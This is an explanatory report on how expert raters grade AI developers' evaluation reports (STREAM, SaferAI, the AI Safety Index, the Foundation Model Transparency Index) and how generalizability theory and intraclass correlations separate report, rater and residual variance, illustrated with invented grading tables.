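# Separating rater and item variance in expert grading of AI evaluation reports

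## How experts grade AI evaluation reports

An AI evaluation report explains how a developer or outside tester tested an AI model and what it concluded from the results. Most come out alongside a new model, under names such as "model card" or "system card". Experts outside the companies have begun to grade these reports, and two experts do not always give the same report the same grade.

Experts' grades vary because some reports are better than others, some experts are stricter, experts make mistakes, and they may want different things from a report. Statisticians call the part of the variation that comes from one source a variance component. Separating rater variance from item variance means estimating the size of each component. These estimates are useful because the remedy for a gap between two grades can depend on its cause. A second reading will close the gap if one expert overlooked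 a table, but not if the two disagree about what a developer owes its readers.

### What the reports contain and why outsiders grade them

The chemical and biological sections are fairly typical of these reports. The developer tests the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, and publishes the scores. It may compare them with human experts' scores. It then says how serious it thinks the risk is that the model could help someone make a weapon.

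In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency in what AI evaluation reports disclose and proposed a standard for what developers should include. The standard covers the threat each test addresses, how the test works and who grades it, and the methods used to get the model's best performance (elicitation). It also covers the scores with their uncertainty, a human or other baseline, and the reasoning from the scores to a conclusion about risk.

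The main reason for outsiders to check AI evaluation reports is that companies base safety claims on them. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments also need the evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Developers write the reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely. There are also bad precedents in other industries, such as Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

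*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of how the version of a test can change the conclusion a reader draws. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI's report on its model o3 used a version in which each question has a single correct choice, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires the model to select every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did name the version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. Still, someone who read only the o3 report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting these protocols.

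STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can satisfy it fully while describing a poor test, provided the description lets an outsider see that the test is poor. That seems a sensible limit for a first standard, but an expert who thinks a good report has to describe good tests would grade the same report lower.

### Raters, items, criteria and frameworks

A rater is an expert who grades evaluation reports. An item is whatever receives a grade, which can be a whole report or one criterion applied to one report. A criterion is one line of a rubric, such as whether the report states the uncertainty of its scores.

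A framework is a view of what a good report must do. It comprises the criteria, what they mean, how much each one counts and how high the bar for passing them lies. Two raters can work from the same printed rubric and still hold different frameworks, because a phrase like "in sufficient detail" leaves each of them to decide what is sufficient. (AI companies also publish "safety frameworks", which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. The shared word is an accident.)

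Raters, who judge the developer's report on an evaluation, are easy to confuse with the graders who mark the model's answers during the evaluation. Many benchmarks need graders because they pose open-ended questions, and for biology the graders are often a few biologists with doctorates.

This confusion can easily arise because STREAM has a criterion about agreement among an evaluation's graders. A developer gets partial credit for stating whether agreement was high, and full credit for either giving a statistic or explaining why none is suitable and describing the disagreements in words. In an example McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate the criterion, an imaginary developer reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. Alpha is a common index of agreement on which 1 is perfect. A report that included this figure would do well on the criterion, but the 0.81 has no bearing on whether two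 raters would agree about the rest of the report.

### Grading reports against STREAM

Of the public grading schemes considered here, only the comparison by Reed and colleagues grades evaluation reports themselves. They chose three from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of the time: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The raters used STREAM, whose 28 criteria include some that apply only to certain kinds of test. They applied most criteria separately to each benchmark in a report, so a typical item was one criterion applied to one benchmark's write-up. They applied the criteria on interpretation once per report. The raters marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, which STREAM's scoring system converts to 1, 0.5 and 0 points.

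For most benchmarks, two of the three authors graded independently. Each went through the elements of a criterion, noted the passages that met them, chose a level and wrote a short rationale. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report because time ran short. All three authors then met to review every judgement. They settled disagreements by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. The companies' safety teams saw the results and could object before the authors finalised them. In the final results, 16 of the 23 criteria were met in full or in part by at least one report, and no report met the other seven.

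The paper presents those final levels but does not report how often the two analysts differed before the meetings, so a reader cannot tell whether they reached consensus easily. After the meetings, the levels were also no longer independent opinions, which matters for any later analysis of them.

McCaslin and colleagues had earlier run a trial with more raters. To check whether independent reviewers would mostly apply their standard alike, they had five people score the same two recent reports using a draft of it. This design is promising for studying disagreement, but the trial was meant to fix problems in the draft, and the team reworded the standard in response. The scores therefore apply to the earlier wording.

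Reed and colleagues acknowledge that "reasonable observers could disagree with some of our assessments" while applying the same rubric. Observers could also disagree, they add, about whether particular criteria are applicable or appropriate.

One of the seven criteria that no report met requires the developer to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it did not say how the results would combine into a higher or lower judgement of risk. Raters could disagree about this criterion for several reasons. One might overlook the thresholds by mistake. Another might give partial credit for them, while a third might decide that they fall short of the minimum. A fourth might want to remove the criterion from the rubric as premature, because developers have defensible reasons for weighing evidence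 as a whole while the science is young. The first and third raters would both record "not satisfied", although only the third had considered the thresholds. The open question is how much anyone can learn from the grading sheets about why raters differ, and what further information they would need.

### Schemes that grade companies and their policies

The other well-known schemes grade things closely related to evaluation reports. They are still worth examining closely because their organisers also had to decide who grades what, on which scale, and with how much freedom.

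*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. SaferAI's first round, in 2024, also covered system cards. The team dropped them partly because their depth varies so much, even between models from one company, that they are hard to assess consistently. The team graded each company on 65 weighted criteria, making 780 items in total, and gave each item a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at both ends of the scale because the team thought it more important to distinguish absence from a bare mention than to make fine distinctions in the middle.

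One researcher initially scored three of the four parts of the rubric, and a second scored the remaining part, on governance. Two more people then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. This procedure probably catches slips, but the reviewers could see the first person's score for each item, so nobody can work out how much two people scoring independently would have differed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. They provide no agreement figure, but they do provide over 100,000 words of rationale and suggestions, with quotations from the policies, so that readers can check any score they doubt.

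Stelling and colleagues' results also show that a ranking can depend on the framework. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute this to what each scheme rewards, since theirs credits explicit commitments in a policy and others also credit safety research and model cards. If that is right, the order could change without anyone misreading anything. However, the two teams also looked at different evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the framework.

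The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves far more to the individual rater. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains. The panel mixed machine-learning professors, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, with people from governance and advocacy. The evidence included system cards, research papers, policy documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. The domain closest to evaluation reports is Risk Assessment, which includes indicators for dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside review.

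An item is one company in one domain, so there are 54 items. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving letters from A+ to F based on absolute standards. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. It supplied a summary of relevant laws and codes as context and encouraged the experts to use their own judgement. It then converted the letters to grade points (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and averaged the domain scores to get an overall grade.

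The Future of Life Institute publishes average grades but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. In Risk Assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. That average could come from three reviewers who all gave a C+ (2.3 points), or from three who gave an A−, a C+ and a D, since 3.7, 2.3 and 1.0 average 2.33. A company trying to improve would want to know which. The institute says that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments", and that there is a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the panel consistent. When experts are matched to domains, a low grade in one domain may also reflect the specialists who graded it.

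### What the published agreement figures cover

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project that began at Stanford, scores AI developers on what they disclose. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point or none. A few concern evaluations directly, such as the one on whether a developer releases enough for outsiders to reproduce its risk tests. In all three editions, two team members independently scored each developer on every indicator, and each edition reports how often they agreed.

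*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) covered ten developers, which gave 1,000 pairs, and the two scorers agreed on 85.2% of them. Because only two scores were possible, they would have agreed on many pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by its largest possible value.

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

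The 2023 edition gives a kappa of 0.67. Working backwards, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the pairs, and the scorers closed roughly two thirds of the remaining gap to perfect agreement. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the indicators and covered 14 developers, with 85.3% agreement. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report 89.4% for 13 developers. Sharper wording, rather than more careful scoring, could account for some or all of this rise, because the team had also rewritten the rubric. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and several became more exact. For instance, developers used to earn a point for any clear description of multiple capabilities, but they now have to list the capabilities they specifically optimised for during post-training.

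| Scheme | What receives a grade | Scale | Initial grades per item | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | One criterion, for one benchmark or one report | Three levels | Two for most, one for Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |
| Stelling and colleagues | One criterion, for one company's safety policy | Seven percentages | One, then review by two others | None |
| Future of Life Institute | One company in one domain | Letters, A+ to F | One from each expert assigned to the domain | None |
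| Foundation Model Transparency Index | One indicator, for one developer | 0 or 1 | Two | 85.2%, 85.3% and 89.4% |

An agreement rate is useful, but it doesn't show how the disagreements were distributed. The scorers of the 2023 edition differed on 148 pairs. If the same person withheld the point in nearly all of them, one scorer was simply stricter. If the disagreements fell mostly on a handful of indicators, the wording of those indicators is the more likely cause. If they fell mostly on one developer, something about that developer's documents divided the scorers. All three patterns would produce the same 85.2% agreement rate. Both scorers also came from the team behind the Index, so they presumably shared much of its view of what transparency requires. Their high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how an outsider with another framework would have scored.

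No one appears to have published a variance decomposition of expert grades of AI evaluation reports, which would estimate how much of the variation comes from the reports, the raters, and particular raters' reactions to particular reports. Related schemes do not seem to have one either. Some of the data needed for one must exist. The transparency index's scorers produced two independent scores for each of 3,700 pairs over three years, and the Future of Life Institute has its reviewers' separate grades, although it has promised to keep them confidential.

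## Splitting grades into report, rater and residual variance

To split the variance in grades, an analyst needs a table of independent grades. The simplest comes from a crossed design, in which every rater grades every report. In this invented example, three raters each graded the same four evaluation reports, giving each report one overall grade from 0 to 10.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Report average |
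|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Report 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Report 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Report 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All three raters ranked report 1 first and report 4 last. Rater A gave every report a higher grade than rater C did, and raters B and C disagreed about whether report 2 or report 3 was better. A variance decomposition measures the size of each of these patterns.

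### The crossed model

The model treats each grade as a sum of four terms:

grade = overall mean + report effect + rater effect + residual

The overall mean is 4.5. A report effect is a report's average minus the overall mean, so the four report effects are +2.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. A rater effect is a rater's average minus the overall mean, and it measures severity. A's effect is +1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. The residual is what remains of a grade after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. For B's grade of report 2, those three terms add up to 4.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 5. B gave it a 6, so the residual is +1.

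Eight of the twelve residuals are zero. The other four belong to B, who has +1 on report 2 and −1 on report 3, and C, who has −1 and +1. A's residuals are all zero, but this isn't evidence that A graded better than the others. B and C departed from the prediction in opposite directions, which left the averages in line with A's grades. A rater who noticed a real flaw that the other two missed would also have a large residual.

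When each rater grades each report only once, the residual combines the rater's particular reaction to that report with the noise that would appear if the rater graded it again. The model also assumes that grades are evenly spaced, so the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8.

Analysts use this model within generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Robert Brennan published an extended treatment in 2001. The earlier classical test theory splits a score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory uses analysis of variance to divide that error among its sources, as Brennan explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003).

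Under the theory, investigators must also define a universe of raters, meaning all the raters they would accept in place of the ones they used. In Brennan (1992), *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, one investigator of writing skill accepts college instructors with a doctorate in English, while another might want high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but results for one universe may be of little use to someone interested in the other. Similarly, the average grade for an AI evaluation report could differ between a universe of biosecurity specialists and a universe of benchmark designers.

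A report's effect depends on its average grade over all acceptable raters, which generalizability theory calls its universe score. The averages in the table only estimate this score. That score may not be the right grade. If all those raters overlooked the same flaw, the score would be too high, and the decomposition would not show the error.

The variance components are the variances of these effects across the reports, the raters and all the pairs of the two. If the reports and raters are random samples, the effects are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

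variance of a single grade = report variance + rater variance + residual variance

Brennan concedes that the assumption of random sampling is seldom literally true, and it is certainly hard to justify for a hand-picked panel. The model doesn't require the grades to be normally distributed.

### From averages to variance components

The variance of the four report averages is 4.33, which is a little too high as an estimate of the report variance because each average also contains three residuals. The residuals would make the averages differ even if the reports were equally good. The standard method estimates this excess and subtracts it.

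Analysts first calculate a mean square for each source. They square each effect, count it once for every grade it applies to, add up the results, and divide by the degrees of freedom, the number of effects free to vary. The four report effects must sum to zero, so only three are free. Two of the three rater effects are free for the same reason. The residuals must sum to zero along every row and every column, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6 free.

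- Reports: 3 × (6.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25) = 39, and 39 / 3 = 13.
- Raters: 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 8, and 8 / 2 = 4.
- Residuals: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and 4 / 6 = 0.667.

The next step depends on what each mean square would equal on average if someone repeated the study many times with new reports and raters. The average grade of a report is the sum of the overall mean, the report's effect, the average of the three rater effects and the average of the three residuals. The overall mean and the average rater effect are the same for every report, so they can't make one report's average differ from another's. Only the report effects and the averaged residuals can. Averaging three uncorrelated residuals cuts their variance to a third, so the variance of the report averages has an expected value of report variance + residual variance / 3. The mean square for reports is three times the variance of the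 averages, and its expected value is also three times as large:

expected mean square for reports = 3 × report variance + residual variance

The same reasoning applies to the rater averages, except that each contains four residuals, one per report. The residual mean square estimates the residual variance directly. Setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value gives three equations with three unknowns.

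| Source | Mean square | Expected value | Estimated component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 13 | 3 × report + residual | (13 − 0.667) / 3 = 4.11 | 73% |
| Raters | 4 | 4 × rater + residual | (4 − 0.667) / 4 = 0.83 | 15% |
| Residual | 0.667 | residual | 0.67 | 12% |

The components add up to 5.61, but the ordinary variance of the twelve grades is 4.64. The sum estimates the variance among grades that each come from a new report and a new rater. The twelve grades vary less because they share only four reports and three raters.

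*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from the Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this approach the method of moments and says it takes the least computation of the ways to estimate the components but is also the crudest. For example, it can give a negative variance estimate. If three equally strict raters happened to have very close averages, the mean square for raters could be smaller than the residual mean square subtracted from it. Analysts usually report zero in that case.

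### Ranking reports and holding them to a standard

Suppose a report needs a 5 to pass. Rater A would pass reports 1, 2 and 3, rater B would pass reports 1 and 2, and rater C would pass only report 1. Severity matters a great deal for deciding which reports pass, but much less for ranking them, because a strict rater lowers every grade by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. There are therefore two reliability coefficients, one for relative use (ranking reports) and one for absolute use (comparing them with a fixed standard).

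Each coefficient is the report variance divided by the sum of the report variance and an error variance. If *n* raters grade each report, its average grade includes the average rater effect and the average residual. Their variances are the rater variance and the residual variance, each divided by *n*. Both count as error for absolute use, but for relative use the average rater effect is the same for every report and drops out.

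relative coefficient = report variance / (report variance + residual variance / *n*)

absolute coefficient = report variance / (report variance + (rater variance + residual variance) / *n*)

With one rater, the relative coefficient is 4.11 / (4.11 + 0.67) = 0.86, and the absolute coefficient is 4.11 / (4.11 + 0.83 + 0.67) = 0.73. With the average of three raters, they are 4.11 / (4.11 + 0.22) = 0.95 and 4.11 / (4.11 + 0.28 + 0.22) = 0.89. Brennan calls the relative version the "generalizability coefficient" and the absolute one the "dependability coefficient". The relative coefficient approximates the expected correlation between the average grades of two panels of the same size from the same universe.

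Rater severity cancels out of comparisons between reports only if the same raters grade every report. If the one analyst who first assessed the Gemini report for Reed and colleagues was unusually strict, Gemini's initial levels would be low relative to those of the other two reports, and rater variance would be part of the error even in a ranking.

A coefficient also depends on how much the reports differ. If the report variance in the example were 1 instead of 4.11, the same raters making the same errors would have a relative coefficient of 0.60 and an absolute coefficient of 0.40. Raters who look unreliable when grading three similar reports from leading developers could therefore look excellent if a two-page announcement were added to the set. Brennan advises reporting error variances alongside the coefficients. The square root of the absolute error variance is a standard error in grade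 points, which does not depend on how much the reports differ. In the example, it is 1.22 for one rater and 0.71 for the average of three.

Brennan also describes a version of the absolute coefficient for a particular pass mark. It adds the squared distance between the overall mean and the pass mark to both the numerator and the denominator, because it is easier to decide whether reports pass when most of them are far from the mark. With a pass mark of 7, the coefficient for three raters in the example rises from 0.89 to 0.95, after a correction for error in the estimated mean. The coefficient describes decisions about reports in general, so it can be high even when the decision about one report is little better than chance. Report 1, for example, has grades of 8, 7 and 6, which average exactly 7.

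### Intraclass correlations

Many studies of raters report an intraclass correlation instead of variance components. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) describe six forms of this statistic and complain that researchers often fail to say which one they used. The forms differ in whether each report has its own raters or all reports share them, whether the raters are a sample from a larger pool, and whether the statistic describes the reliability of one grade or of an average.

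For a crossed design in which each rater grades each report once, the two main formulas are as follows, where *k* is the number of raters in the study.

ICC(2,1) = (reports − residual) / (reports + (*k* − 1) × residual + *k* × (raters − residual) / number of reports)

ICC(3,1) = (reports − residual) / (reports + (*k* − 1) × residual)

"Reports", "raters" and "residual" stand for the three mean squares. In the example, the absolute coefficient for one rater, ICC(2,1), is 12.33 / 16.83 = 0.73, and the relative coefficient, ICC(3,1), is 12.33 / 14.33 = 0.86. Both are calculated from the mean squares without working out the variance components first.

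McGraw and Wong (1996) introduced labels that are easier to follow, with A for agreement (absolute use) and C for consistency (relative use).

| Use | Grade | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | One rater | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | 0.86 |
| Absolute | One rater | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | 0.73 |
| Relative | Average of three | ICC(3,*k*) | ICC(C,*k*) | 0.95 |
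| Absolute | Average of three | ICC(2,*k*) | ICC(A,*k*) | 0.89 |

The choice can matter much more than it does here. Shrout and Fleiss analysed four judges' ratings of six targets and got 0.29 for ICC(2,1) and 0.71 for ICC(3,1). The two figures differ so much because some judges were far more severe than others. In the ratings, which AgreeStat reprints in a book on rater agreement, one judge's average was 7.67 and another's was 2.5. By the method above, differences in the judges' severity account for about 59% of the variance in a single rating, the targets for 29% and the residual for 12%. Those judges' ratings would be quite useful for ranking the targets, but nearly useless for applying a pass mark unless someone first adjusted for severity.

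Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency should count as reliability. Bartko argued in the 1970s that only agreement should. Shrout and Fleiss replied that differences in severity don't matter when the same judges do all the ratings and the investigator only wants to correlate their averages with something else. Their argument seems right for a single panel that publishes a ranking, but it doesn't apply to a panel that publishes letter grades based on absolute standards, as the Future of Life Institute's does.

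Shrout and Fleiss's version of consistency treats raters as fixed, which assumes that the researcher doesn't want to generalise beyond them. McGraw and Wong separated the question of whether raters are fixed from the choice between agreement and consistency, but ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, find that methodological articles still confuse the two. They argue that researchers should rarely, if ever, treat raters as fixed. They also warn that, with so many coefficients available, a researcher could search for the most flattering one. An "ICC = 0.71" in a study of expert graders therefore means little unless the study specifies which form of ICC it used.

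Brennan shows that Cohen's kappa, which the transparency index team used for its two scorers, corrects for chance in the same way as the absolute coefficient but defines agreement differently. Kappa counts only exact matches, while the absolute coefficient also gives more credit the further both grades lie on the same side of a pass mark.

### Projecting to other numbers of raters

In generalizability theory, a G study estimates the variance components, and D studies use those estimates in later calculations. For example, an organiser who has graded a few reports with three raters can change *n*, the number of raters, in the formulas to estimate how reliable the grades from a larger or smaller panel would be.

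| Raters per report | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient | Standard error for absolute use, in grade points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.39 |

When only a coefficient is available, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the same projections. If *R* is the coefficient for one rater, the coefficient for *n* raters is *nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*). For example, if *R* is 0.86, the coefficient for three raters is 0.95.

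Adding raters brings quickly diminishing returns. Brennan calculates that raising a relative coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more observations, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. In the example, an absolute coefficient of 0.90 requires four raters and 0.95 requires seven. The projection also assumes that the new raters come from the same universe as the old ones. If the first three were colleagues and the next four came from other institutions with different habits, the true gain would probably be smaller.

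A single coefficient can also hide differences between kinds of documents. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, had 24 automated scoring systems grade student essays and grouped the essays by how predictable their wording was. The absolute coefficient was 0.88 for the most predictable group and 0.84 for the least, so the least predictable essays needed more scoring to reach the same target. The difference is small, but it could be larger among evaluation reports, which vary widely in length and detail.

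### Adding criteria as a third source

Most rubrics produce one grade for each criterion instead of a single overall grade. If every rater applies every criterion to every report, the design has seven variance components.

| Component | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Report | Some reports are better than others across all raters and criteria. |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter than others across all reports and criteria. |
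| Criterion | Some criteria are harder to meet than others. |
| Report × rater | A rater grades a particular report unusually high or low across its criteria. |
| Report × criterion | A report has strengths and weaknesses that show up whoever grades it. |
| Rater × criterion | A rater is unusually strict or lenient about a particular criterion in every report. |
| Report × rater × criterion | A rater reacts unusually to one criterion in one report. This is the residual, so it also contains noise. |

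A rater who insists on very precise uncertainty figures in every report would add to the rater × criterion variance component. In a table of overall grades, this rater would just look harsh in general.

The estimates still come from mean squares, but the mean square for reports now also contains variance from the report × rater and report × criterion interactions, so the analyst subtracts the mean squares for both. Both contain the residual variance, so subtracting them removes it twice, and the analyst has to add it back once. In an exercise from Brennan's module, 100 people answer five essay questions and six raters grade every answer. Each person receives 30 grades, so the variance between people is (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16) / 30 = 0.15.

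To project the coefficients for a new design, an organiser divides each component by the number of raters, criteria or both that the grades average over. The relative error variance is then

report × rater / number of raters + report × criterion / number of criteria + residual / (number of raters × number of criteria)

For absolute use, the organiser also adds the rater, criterion and rater × criterion components, each divided in the same way.

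In the main example in Brennan's module, people each write on several essay prompts. The people correspond to reports and the prompts to criteria. The variance components are 0.25 for people, 0.06 for prompts, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for person × prompt, 0.04 for person × rater, 0 for prompt × rater, and 0.12 for the residual. With three prompts and two raters, the relative coefficient is 0.74 and the absolute coefficient is 0.68. Doubling the prompts raises the relative coefficient to 0.82, but doubling the raters raises it only to 0.78, although both changes produce twelve grades per person. Adding prompts helps more because people's results vary more from prompt to prompt than from rater to rater.

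Spearman–Brown would predict 0.85 in both cases, because it assumes that doubling the number of grades halves every part of the error. The formula fails here because doubling the prompts does not reduce the person × rater component.

The imbalance can be even larger in real data. Brennan reanalyses a Californian science assessment in which three raters scored students on five practical tasks. Differences in rater severity contributed almost no variance (0.003), while the student × task component was 0.493, larger than the 0.298 for students. Using ten tasks with one rater would take two thirds of the scoring work of five tasks with three raters, and would raise the absolute coefficient from 0.70 to 0.80. Those raters had a predetermined rubric for each task, so it would be rash to expect such small rater components from experts deciding whether a developer has described its elicitation "in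 sufficient detail".

It also matters whether the criteria are a sample or the whole standard. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, used two human raters and seven AI models to grade essays of two types, story narration and email response. They treated the types as fixed because any repeat of the exam would include the same two, and they treated the particular tasks as random because those would change. Someone who grades reports against STREAM could likewise treat its criteria as fixed, since the aim is to measure how well a report meets that standard.

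Fixing the criteria moves the report × criterion component from the error to the report variance. In Brennan's essay example, fixing the prompts raises the relative coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 with no change in the grades or the raters. However, the higher coefficient applies only to those prompts, so an investigator could not use it to predict what would happen with others. For evaluation reports, a high coefficient with fixed criteria would show that raters from the same universe can apply that rubric dependably. An expert who thinks the rubric has the wrong criteria could accept this finding and still reject the grades.

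Organisers may also give each criterion its own raters, much as the Future of Life Institute matches experts to domains. In Brennan's example, using a different pair of raters for each of the three prompts raises the relative coefficient from 0.74 to 0.76, because six raters contribute to each person's average. However, because each rater grades only one prompt, organisers can no longer tell whether a strict rater is strict in general or only on that prompt.

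### Estimating the components when grades are missing

The mean-square formulas need a complete table of grades. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlations in One-Factor Studies* notes that this applies to both Shrout and Fleiss's calculations and McGraw and Wong's. Experts who grade long technical reports in their spare time will often leave gaps. Dropping every report with a missing grade is a poor solution because, as Chiu (1999) warns in *Scoring Performance Assessments Based on Judgements*, using only part of the data can make the estimates unstable.

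A missing grade also distorts simple averages. Suppose rater B never graded report 4, the weakest. B's average would rise from 4.5 to 5.33, and B would appear almost as lenient as A, whose average is 5.5. On the three reports they both graded, however, A's average is 6.33, one point above B's, which is the same difference as in the complete table.

Analysts handle this with a mixed model, a regression that combines fixed quantities, such as the overall mean, with random effects, such as those of reports and raters. It uses the crossed model's equation and assumes that the effects are normally distributed with unknown variances. Software searches for the variances that would make the observed grades most probable. This method uses every available grade and adjusts its estimate of B's severity for which reports B graded. The usual version, restricted maximum likelihood, also accounts for the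 overall mean being an estimate. With a complete table and no negative estimates, it gives the same answers as the mean squares, which in the example are 4.11, 0.83 and 0.67. With only three raters, the rater variance is very uncertain whichever method the analyst uses.

Mixed models can't correct for every pattern of missing grades. If raters skip the reports they think are worst, the missing grades would have been lower than the model predicts, and the estimates may be biased. Different reports also need to have some raters in common. As ten Hove and colleagues explain, when each report has its own set of raters, a rater's general severity can't be separated from the rater's reaction to that report.

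## Severity, noise and disagreement about the framework

Even good estimates of the variance components don't explain why the raters differed. In the invented example, rater C was severe in general and graded report 2 even lower than that severity predicts. C may be hard to please, may have been tired that day, or may think report 2 fails at something the other two raters don't care about.

### Seven reasons for an unusual grade

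A rater's grades can differ from the rest of the panel's for at least seven reasons. The last two columns show which variance component each reason appears in, first when raters give each report one overall grade and then when they grade each criterion.

| Reason | Example | Overall grades | Criterion grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity from habit | A rater thinks as well of a report as the others do, but calls it a 6 where they call it a 7. | Rater | Rater |
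| Occasion noise | The rater would have given a different grade on another day. | Residual | Residual, or report × rater if a mood lasts for a whole report |
| Misreading of the report | The rater misses a table in an appendix. | Residual | Residual, or report × rater if the table bears on several criteria |
| Different reading of a criterion | One rater thinks that "states its uncertainty" requires confidence intervals, and another accepts a written caveat. | Rater and residual | Rater × criterion and residual |
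| Different weights | One rater cares most about the threat model, and another about uncertainty. | Residual, and often rater | None |
| Different standard for passing | Two raters agree on what a criterion asks for, but one wants more of it before giving credit. | Mostly rater | Rater, or rater × criterion if it concerns one criterion |
| Rejection of a criterion | The rater thinks the criterion doesn't belong in the rubric. | Residual, and often rater | Rater × criterion and residual, or a missing grade |

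A rater's framework consists of the criteria they choose, how they interpret and weight them, and the standards they apply. Scores also vary because of habit, occasion noise and misreadings, which are not part of the framework. The variance components don't separate these two sources of variation. A large rater component could mean that some raters use the bottom of the scale out of habit, or that they have thought hard about what developers owe the public and expect more from them. The residual mixes mistakes with differences in how raters weight the criteria.

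The same reason for disagreement can also appear in different variance components, depending on the reports. Suppose a rater insists on confidence intervals. If every report has written caveats but no intervals, the rater marks them all down equally on that criterion, which adds to the rater × criterion component. If half the reports have intervals, the rater marks down only the other half, and some of the disagreement moves into the residual. Occasion noise can look like severity, for example when a rater grades all the reports in one afternoon while irritable.

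### Raters who differ only in their weights

Two more raters, D and E, grade reports 2 and 3 on two criteria and agree on every score. Report 2 gets an 8 for its threat model and a 2 for its treatment of uncertainty, and report 3 gets a 2 and an 8. D gives the threat model a weight of 0.7 and uncertainty 0.3, and E reverses the weights.

| | Threat model | Uncertainty | D's overall grade | E's overall grade |
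|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 2 | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Report 3 | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

Both reports and both raters average 5, so every report effect and rater effect is zero. The residuals are +1.2 and −1.2. An analyst with only the overall grades would attribute all the variance to the residual and calculate a reliability coefficient of zero. With the criterion grades, the analyst would find no rater variance of any kind, because D and E give identical criterion grades.

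Now suppose E shares D's weights but enters the two overall grades in the wrong rows. The table of overall grades would be the same, so no statistical method could distinguish the clerical error from the difference in weights without information beyond those four numbers.

With two criteria, the gap between the raters' overall grades for a report is the difference in their weights times the difference between the report's two scores. For report 2, that is 0.4 × (8 − 2) = 2.4. A report with a 5 on both criteria would get a 5 from both raters. So how much the raters disagree because of their weights depends on how uneven each report's scores are.

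Different weights can also look like severity. If report 3 had a 6 for its threat model and a 4 for uncertainty, D would give it 5.4 and E would give it 4.6. D's average would be 5.8 and E's 4.2. E would look like a harsh grader, with a rater effect of −0.8 and residuals of only 0.4 in size, but the gap would come from E putting more weight on uncertainty, where both reports are weak. This could easily happen with real evaluation reports. Reed and colleagues found seven STREAM criteria that none of their three reports met, so a rater who put most weight on those seven would seem severe.

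Philosophers of science have studied how reviewers combine several scores into one. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, calls this commensuration and notes that reviewers given identical instructions can still weight the criteria differently. The US National Institutes of Health even told its grant reviewers to weigh the criteria however they saw fit, much as the Future of Life Institute leaves weights to its panel.

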